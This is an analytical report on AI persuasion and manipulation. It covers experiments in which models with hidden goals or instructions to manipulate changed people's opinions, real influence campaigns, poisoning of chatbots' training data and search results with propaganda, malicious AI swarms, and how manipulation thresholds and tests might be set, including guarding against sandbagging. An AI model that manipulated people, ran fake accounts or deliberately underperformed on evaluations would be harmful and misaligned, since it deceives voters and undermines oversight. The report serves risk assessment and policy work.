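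In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the number of people who changed sides did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups. Replies that stirred up fear or guilt were even associated with less change in belief. A model that manipulates more often is therefore not necessarily better at it, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure frequency and effectiveness separately.

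The counts of tactics are less certain than the counts of people because Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to find the tactics. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult examples, their answers agreed only weakly with the model's and no better than chance with laypeople's.

Results in one field did not predict those in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the chat without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious. The health cards were written as user reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing.

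Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between India and the other two countries and recommend testing a model wherever people will use it. The recommendation is sensible, but their evidence for it is weaker than it looks because they pooled the groups that chatted with the model and the group that read cards when comparing countries. Indian participants may have answered the questions differently whether or not they had talked to an AI.

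### From a survey to an election

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted the participants in their contest between AI and human experts, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign using such conversations would therefore do best to hold them shortly before the vote or to repeat them, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

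A small effect persisted for ten months, which is some evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. They would have had little reason to keep that up for so long.

People also have to take part in the conversation. The participants in these studies had signed up for paid research, and those in the 2026 policy experiments typically spent 14 minutes discussing an issue that someone else had chosen. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. Voters may still not choose to start one with a stranger's chatbot. If 1% of a country's voters had a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 study, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.13 points at first, and about 0.02 points of that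 would remain ten months later. A change that small could decide a very close vote, but in a real campaign the other side would also be trying to persuade people.

Participants in some of the studies knew they were talking to an AI, and in the election experiments they also knew it would try to persuade them. A covert campaign would hide both facts. People might resist less if they were unaware of the attempt, so the experiments may understate the danger. However, the AI was also effective in the 2026 study, where participants did not know what they were talking to, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The labels the AI Act requires may therefore give voters useful information but do little to protect them from persuasion.

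Changing an opinion is also different from changing what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that measured both. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Testing whether a model changes opinions may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can get people to act.

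The contest with expert persuaders also tested behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away a few pence is also a much smaller decision than changing one's vote. Lin and colleagues measured candidate preferences and voting intentions, but none of these experiments recorded how people actually voted.

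*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, likewise warns that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. This gap is probably smallest for companies whose chatbots people already use, because they would not have to find an audience or persuade anyone to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that a developer could influence public debate through the positions its model will or will not argue for.

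## What have AI-assisted influence campaigns achieved so far?

AI has made influence campaigns cheaper to run, but no public evidence shows that an AI-assisted campaign has changed an election result. Operators use language models to write posts, rewrite news stories, translate text and manage fake accounts. Most of the campaigns that investigators have described in detail reached few real people. More successful campaigns may have gone undetected, though, so the known cases may not be typical.

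### From content to votes

A campaign can change an election result only if its operators produce and distribute content, and people see it, believe it and act differently because of it.

AI reduces the cost of producing content more than any other cost of an influence campaign. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. One person using a language model could now write that many short posts in a day.

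Models also save operators some of the work of distributing content. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several social media platforms. But operators still have to find an audience. New accounts start without followers, platforms suspend the fake accounts they find, and an advert costs the same to place whether a person or a model wrote it.

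*Don't panic yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that attention is the main bottleneck, because people have limited time and already receive more political messages during an election than they can take in. Many of the messages they see have little effect. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

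AI can persuade people outside the laboratory when they have to read what it writes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which estimated that AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. Voters can scroll past a post, unlike complaints departments, which have to read the letters they receive.

### A hypothetical campaign

Suppose a foreign agency runs a covert chatbot, which poses as an ordinary person on social media, in a country with 50 million voters. It holds a full conversation with 2% of them, and 3 in every 100 of those people change their vote:

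50,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 30,000 votes

These figures are invented. The result is 0.06% of the electorate. If all 30,000 people switched from one of two leading candidates to the other and everyone voted, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.12 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. Changing the assumptions gives the following results:

| Assumption | Full conversations | Share who change their vote | Votes changed |
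|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| Electorate of 25 million instead of 50 million | 500,000 | 3% | 15,000 |
| Chatbot twice as persuasive | 1,000,000 | 6% | 60,000 |
| Twice as many conversations | 2,000,000 | 3% | 60,000 |
| Only 10,000 conversations | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Only 10,000 conversations, chatbot twice as persuasive | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |
| Only 10,000 conversations, everyone persuaded | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

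Doubling the number of conversations has the same effect as doubling persuasiveness, because the formula multiplies the two. In practice, though, the number of conversations can vary far more than persuasiveness. In the experiments against expert persuaders, AI was less than twice as effective as elite debaters, while a campaign's audience can range from a few thousand people to several million. With 10,000 conversations, even a chatbot that persuaded everyone would change fewer votes than the starting case.

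The 2% is also a generous assumption. If one in 50 people the chatbot contacted stayed for a full conversation, the agency would have to contact all 50 million voters. It would need 100,000 fake accounts if each could contact 500 people before the platform suspended it.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of AI's effect on a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost unchanged from other outlets, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, one of which named OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020. Other notes showed that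 the operators had told it to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles the site published before and after the switch, from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. The researchers chose those months as the baseline because the operators had slowed down just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. The range of topics also widened, with more about crime and guns even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

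Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from both periods. Articles from each period increased readers' agreement with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The study is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce. It is less clear how much of the increase in output AI caused, since Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have made other changes at the same time. They also measured output rather than readership, and survey participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to.

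The site's greatest success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. According to Wack and colleagues, the operators crafted such stories carefully, and the mass of rewritten news around them probably made the site look genuine. AI helped produce the rewritten news, but the yacht story spread because real people with large audiences shared it.

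### What AI companies report

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, and OpenAI publishes regular reports on the accounts it bans. It rates some campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a cluster of accounts with apparent links to China, one of whose posts included a cartoon of the Philippine president taking drugs. The report puts the cluster in Category One, the lowest, because it was active on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience.

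A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was more elaborate. Its operators promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies, some credited to the wrong people. A paper on migration, for example, was credited to an Australian food scientist.

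Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which means activity on several platforms and some signs of a real audience. Even if every follower were a real person and none followed more than one channel, a dozen such channels would have at most 240,000 followers across several countries.

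Some campaigns do not need a large audience. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the user also had it edit status reports on a much wider effort to suppress dissent. The tactics included thousands of fake accounts, which operators used partly to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). Such a campaign succeeds if one critic loses an account or stops posting, so the vote calculation above does not measure its harm.

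Drawing on investigations by several AI providers, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that people had widely shared content from AI-assisted campaigns. They also cite an estimate that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The estimate probably excludes some AI-written text, which is hard to recognise. Their evidence also predates the 2026 elections.

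An AI company has an interest in how campaigns that used its own product are judged, since a report of a small campaign caught early reflects well on it. OpenAI publishes enough detail for others to check some of its claims, such as those about copied articles and follower counts. It knows much less about what the same operators do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and rarely stay on one platform.

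### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI altered the results of the 2024 elections, according to *The AI election panic*, a Tech Policy Press commentary critical of the alarm about AI. Many commentators had expected AI to cause serious disruption. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

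Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election is a prominent recent case of suspected online manipulation, but it is weak evidence about AI. Coordinated accounts and paid influencers can promote a candidate without a language model. The annulment does not establish whether AI produced what voters saw or how many of them changed their minds.

AI was much more visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In mid-October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, though it was not clear that they were using the same tactics against the midterms. Later that month, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees described a Russian campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. It included fake videos of celebrities urging people not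 to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes two similar videos about the Democratic Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and James Talarico. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, linked them to a Russian network known as Storm-1516. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, judged that both were probably made or altered with AI, though he called the one about Brown "fairly low-tech". X removed the original posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

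Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts on six races in five states. It estimated that one post in nine showed signs of coordination or fake identity, and it classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. Yet UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. The post count covers four platforms and the view count only one, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the fake accounts produced a lot of content that few people saw. A Cyabra executive said that real people ran some of the fake accounts. The company did not establish where the networks came from and had no evidence that they changed any votes.

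Domestic campaigns avoided the problem of distribution by buying advertising. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Many did not disclose the use of AI, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026), and one showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The sponsors had no need to hide, and their adverts probably reached far more voters than the fake accounts did.

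Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so the Russian campaign did not prevent the outcome it seems to have opposed. It may still have reduced the vote for individual candidates, because a party can win nationally even if a smear lowers its support in one state.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

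Some operators may be trying to reach people through the chatbots they already use. A group of pro-Kremlin websites known as the "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and get little human traffic, which suggests that they are meant for the programs that collect web text for AI companies. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this tactic "LLM grooming". If a developer trains its next model on the articles, the model may repeat their claims.

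Propaganda can also enter a chatbot's answers through web search, without retraining. Drozdiak reports concern that foreign governments could influence AI-assisted search in this way. The tactic would work best on an obscure subject, where a search finds few reliable pages. A developer can exclude a propaganda network's sites from its training data and search results, but only after someone has identified them.

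Successful grooming would remove much of the exposure problem, because the chatbot's company supplies the audience. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by The Standard, found that one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. One American political group now offers candidates a tool that tracks language models' output about them and suggests ways to change it.

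The layout of the Pravda sites is evidence of their operators' intent, but it does not show that the tactic works. To test this, researchers could ask a chatbot the same political questions with and without access to the sites and compare the answers. To test whether the sites influence chatbots through training data, they would need to know which pages the developer had used. They would also need to find out whether people believed the altered answers. In the survey, only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information.

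### Does AI disinformation matter in practice?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already contains more false stories than anyone can read, and most people see very few of them. A small group of committed partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of these stories, because they look for them. If AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, it adds to a supply that already exceeds demand.

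They also argue that better-quality misinformation would have little effect, because people consume far more reliable news. For misinformation to overtake reliable news, AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with image-editing software, but they often put a false caption on a real picture because that works well enough.

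Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, worry about a different method. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another, adapt to people's reactions, work with little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. The agents could join many online communities and express the same opinion in different words. Readers who judge what is normal by what others seem to think would see broad agreement where there was none, so no single post would have to be persuasive.

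*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message to make a topic look popular. Repetition also tends to make a claim more believable. Platforms find many fake networks by looking for accounts that behave alike, so a campaign is harder to detect when a language model rewords the message for each account. Simon and Altay reply that repetition works less well outside experiments, and that the effect disappears when people distrust the source. This is less reassuring for a swarm, whose accounts would pose as trusted members of a community.

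Both sides can cite Russia's 2016 operation. It reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but on Twitter 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that human operators faced. But writing more posts for the same 1% of users would not have helped, so their case depends on whether AI agents can build real followings among people who were not already looking for such content.

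Nobody has yet shown that malicious AI swarms can change public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper about Africa, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues themselves describe the harms as conditional. To establish the danger, they would need to identify a working swarm, measure how many real people interacted with it, and show that opinion changed more in the communities it joined than in similar communities it did not join.

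Simon, Altay and Mercier have better evidence for a narrower claim. Their evidence mostly concerns articles and adverts in wealthy democracies with strong news media, and they acknowledge that AI could do more harm elsewhere. The African paper, for example, describes Mali as having fragmented sources of information and weak gatekeepers. They also set aside chatbots that befriend people under false identities, because in 2023 the idea was entirely speculative. That exception matters more now that experiments have shown AI conversations can change opinions. To extend their argument to swarms, they would need platform data showing that such agents fail to attract real users even when their operators are competent and patient.

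On present evidence, the sceptics are right about the campaigns that investigators have found. It doesn't follow that a better-run campaign would also fail.

### Why success is hard to observe

The known cases are those whose operators made mistakes or used a monitored service. DC Weekly's operators accidentally published their model's notes, and the think tank's website contained a phrase translated too literally from a Slavic language. OpenAI found the think tank because its promoters used ChatGPT. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen their requests.

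Even a successful campaign might not show up in the usual data. In the hypothetical above, changing 30,000 votes out of 50 million moved the gap between the candidates by 0.12 percentage points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, roughly 25 times as large. Ballots are secret, and voters who did not know they were talking to a machine could not report it to a researcher.

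Fewer people now monitor influence campaigns. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) reports that Meta and other platforms have cut the teams that dealt with election disinformation, and that the Trump administration dismantled government teams that did similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic set up "war rooms" to monitor misuse of their models before the midterms, but these cannot replace platform data on who saw what. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Researchers who wanted systematic evidence of how American campaigns use AI had to start their own archive, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

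Operators' own records would help show what these campaigns have achieved. OpenAI has seen some, because Chinese users asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Such reports show how a campaign is organised but are less reliable about its results, since their writers have a reason to impress their superiors.

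## How can a model's capacity for mass manipulation be tested against a threshold?

A provider that signs the Code of Practice must define levels of manipulative ability in advance and compare each new model with them. Researchers can measure in an experiment how far a model changes people's opinions, but the result depends heavily on the topic and the audience, and nobody has established how large an effect is dangerous. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

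### What a tier must contain

The Code calls these levels systemic risk tiers. In Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for them:

- They must be based on the model's capabilities, though they can also take account of propensities, estimates of risk and other metrics.
- They must be measurable.
- They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

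The last condition ensures that there is always another warning point ahead. Without it, a model could pass every tier its provider had defined, and further gains in ability would have no consequences under the provider's own rules. The provider must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

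For most systemic risks, the Code lets a provider use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It does not allow this for the four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation. A provider could therefore decide that a general loss of trust in the media is too vague to divide into tiers, but it must define tiers for manipulation.

The chapter requires measurable tiers without explaining why, but the rest of the procedure would hardly work without them. If a tier were defined only as "dangerously persuasive", two teams could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and the definition would not settle which was right. A company could also decide what the phrase meant after seeing the results, when a delay would be expensive. A tier such as "shifts average opinion by at least 15 points in a specified experiment" leaves less room for interpretation, and the AI Office can check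 whether a model has reached it.

The provider must then add a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues give three reasons for the margin: a model may improve after the test, the test may not have brought out its full ability, and safeguards may fail. If a tier were set at 15 points, for example, a provider might act once a model reached 12.

The tests must meet scientific standards. Their results must be accurate within the experiment (internal validity), which depends on factors such as having enough participants. The results must also be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the experiment (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce the tests. Testers should be at least as skilled at getting the most out of the model as the people likely to misuse it, and should guard against the model deliberately performing badly.

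External validity is the hardest of these standards to meet for manipulation. A paid volunteer who changes her mind in a survey may not behave like a voter, whereas a security flaw that a model finds in a copy of real software is also in the original. Time is another difficulty. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is enough for an online experiment but not for finding out whether people still hold their new opinions months later.

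### One model, several scores

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro show how much a score can depend on the topic. Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of switching sides are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. On public policy, about 46 in 100 people switched after talking to a model with a hidden goal (odds of 0.85), compared with 31 in 100 after reading one-sided cards (odds of 0.45). The odds ratio is about 1.9, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation was no more effective than the cards.

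The rounded switching rates give these approximate ratios for all three topics:

| Topic | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Investments | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health supplements | 0.8 | 1.4 |

If a provider had set its tier at an odds ratio of 2, Gemini 3 Pro would have reached it on investments, missed it on health, and reached it on policy only when told to manipulate. The ratio also depends on what the model is compared with. The health cards used for comparison were unusually convincing, which made the model look weaker, so a provider could lower its model's score by choosing a more persuasive comparison.

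Results also depend on the audience, and the study covered only Britain, America and India. A provider that relied on it would be applying those results to voters in EU countries such as Poland or Portugal.

Software can count manipulative tactics before a model is released, which would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such counts could serve as an early measure of danger if they reliably predicted success, but the evidence is mixed. Attacks on other groups were associated with more change in belief, while appeals to fear or guilt were not, and no tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. A total count therefore adds together tactics that may work in opposite directions.

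The largest gap is distribution. Akbulut and colleagues tested the model as the manipulator in a one-to-one text conversation, not as a tool for writing campaign material, and they acknowledge that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. The Code's definition is mainly about large populations, so one of the most thorough public tests leaves out much of what a tier is supposed to cover.

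### What common benchmarks measure

Most developers publish scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions that software can mark automatically. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. A language model classified all 194,955 questions, after its answers were checked against experts' labels for 597 of them. The model's agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

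Only 642 questions, about one in 300, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and most of those came from two general tests of knowledge and reasoning. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight.

However, Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with less than 2% for each of the other three specified risks. The figure is high because, when linking individual abilities to the four risks, they counted questions about invented facts and social bias as relevant to manipulation. These questions make up nearly all of the total. More than 80% of the questions about invented facts come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, where any wrong answer counted as an invention. A wrong answer to a chemistry question shows that a model is unreliable, but it is almost no evidence of whether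 the model could talk someone out of voting. The 642 questions are therefore the better guide to how well these benchmarks cover manipulation.

The study does not cover developers' private tests or experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues mention the more specialised benchmarks DarkBench, which looks for manipulative design patterns such as flattery, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical requests to persuade. These tests record what a model writes but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative tactics more often in artificially generated conversations than in real ones.

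Weak benchmarks matter because the Code lets providers rely on them to avoid fuller testing. A new model needs no independent external evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, it must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the earlier model in this comparison even if it did not undergo the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

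An ordinary update could make a model more persuasive and still qualify for this exemption. For example, a general benchmark might not have detected the jump in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The provider would have had to suspect that its new training had made the model more persuasive, and then test for persuasiveness specifically.

### Four ways to reach people

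The AI Office discussed risk scenarios with the Code's signatories at a meeting in March 2026. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, proposed sorting the scenarios by how people are exposed to a model. Its four categories are below, with illustrative examples and tests:

| Exposure | Example | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A voter asks the provider's own chatbot about a party | How far the conversation changes the voter's opinion |
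| Third-party application | Another company gives its companion app a hidden political goal | The same, under that company's instructions |
| Agent | The model runs a network of fake accounts | How long it can operate without help, and at what cost |
| Disseminated content | People read model-written posts on other websites | How persuasive the posts are and how many people see them |

This division is useful because each route needs a different test and lets the provider see different things. The provider can study conversations in its own chatbot, but it may never learn where someone has posted a text. Existing experiments cover chatbots best. They also give some idea of the danger from third-party applications, since researchers can write the kind of hidden instructions a dishonest developer would use.

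Separate tests could produce conflicting results, though. A model might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as an agent, and the provider would have to decide whether one failure was enough to place it in the tier. One failure should be enough under a law meant to address the worst foreseeable use, because an average across the four routes could hide the one an attacker would choose.

### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

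Companies were setting capability thresholds before the Code existed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that had since published such policies.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation on 22 September. It covers models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The definition contains no numerical threshold, and evaluators still have to decide what counts as a substantial change and which situations have high stakes. In March 2026, King still described the level as "exploratory".

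Google DeepMind published the next version of the policy, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026 and still listed it as the latest version, 3.1, in late July. It describes manipulation as a misuse risk that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. It also introduces a lower set of levels for significant but less severe risks. These apply to weapons of mass harm and to AI research and misalignment, but not yet to manipulation, which therefore has no intermediate step before the critical level.

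Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, meant to show when a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. These thresholds can combine test results with expert judgement. If a model triggers an alert but the company concludes that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too sensitive, but a threshold that can move after a model crosses it does little to constrain the company unless someone outside sees the reasons. Under the Code, signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and explain each update, so the Office can ask why a threshold was changed.

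Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. One factor in that judgment is whether equally capable models with few safeguards are publicly available, in which case the company considers the added risk likely to be low. This makes sense for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

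OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It said it would instead address persuasion through measures including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop some campaigns, and OpenAI's reports on banned accounts are evidence that the investigations sometimes work. But the measures mostly operate after release and do not set in advance how persuasive a model would have to be for the company to withhold it.

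In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework after its agents hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The changes it described included regular monitoring and protections against dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of its first model with critical cyber capabilities, still linked to the April 2025 revision. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will cover persuasion again. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must have tiers for manipulation in the EU even if its own framework does not cover it.

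Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. It reported in 2025 that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed the red line. A warning that most models trigger does little to identify the dangerous ones, although it may correctly indicate that the ability is widespread.

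Information about these tests tends to become public late. Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the detailed results by topic and country, and the counts of manipulative tactics, came out only in March 2026. Under the Code, signatories must send the AI Office all the relevant results before they place a model on the market. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

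### An illustrative tier

The following example shows what a measurable tier for manipulation might look like. No company or regulator has adopted it, and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Illustrative choice | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | In the month before an election, a small team uses the model to run thousands of accounts that pose as voters and start private conversations | A real campaign might rely on adverts or rewritten news instead |
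| Persuasion test | 3,000 adults in one EU country join one of three groups of equal size, which talk to the new model, the best freely downloadable model or a chatbot that avoids politics | Paid volunteers stay to talk, while voters may ignore a stranger |
| Topics | Six policy issues, drawn at random from a list of 100 | A provider that wrote the list could fill it with issues on which people rarely change their minds |
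| Operating test | The model runs 200 accounts for a week on a closed copy of a social network, with one hour of human help a day | Simulated users may not react as people do |
| Cut-off | The new model shifts opinion by at least 3 points more than the downloadable one, and completes the week in at least half of its runs | Nobody knows how much real harm 3 points would cause |

The provider would also need a rule for uncertainty. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points, then with 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 2.2 points:

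1.96 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.2

A measured difference of 3 points would thus be compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 0.8 to 5.2. If the provider treated the persuasion cut-off as reached only when the whole range was above 3, the new model would need a measured lead of more than 5.2 points. If it acted whenever the range reached 3, a lead of 0.8 would be enough. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the cut-off. The Code's safety margin favours the second, more cautious rule, which also gives the provider a reason to run a larger test, since having 4,000 people in each group would halve the margin of error.

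The choice of comparison is harder to fix. When a better downloadable model comes out, the tested model's lead shrinks and may fall below the cut-off, even though the tested model is as persuasive as before. Human experts would be a more stable standard, but AI has already beaten elite debaters in text conversations, so expert level would not count as a tier the model has yet to reach. A provider could instead keep using a single 2025 model as its standard. The cut-off would then stay in place, but in time it would cover many ordinary models.

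Requiring both tests also creates a loophole. A very persuasive model that could not manage accounts would stay below the tier, even though an operator could write ordinary software to manage them. If passing either test were enough, the tier would include customer-service agents that can run for a week but are not especially persuasive.

Finally, the persuasion test does not separate honest arguments from manipulation. A model that changed minds by explaining accurate evidence clearly would score well. Fact-checking the model's claims would help but not solve the problem, because manipulation can also rely on true statements.

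### Is mass manipulation specific to the most advanced models?

Even a good test leaves a legal difficulty, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training compute makes a model only slightly more persuasive. A provider could therefore argue that available models far below the frontier are already nearly as persuasive as its own, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

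A signatory has to assess manipulation anyway, but it could use the same reasoning to justify a high tier or to claim that releasing its model would add little to an existing danger.

One reply is that a campaign needs more than persuasive conversations, because someone also has to choose targets, create accounts, respond to events and keep hundreds of false identities consistent for weeks. Samwald and colleagues list autonomy, long-term planning, tool use and the ability to work at high volume among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Frontier models may also be more convincing in languages with little training data. For example, a small model that writes good English might write Maltese that native speakers wouldn't trust.

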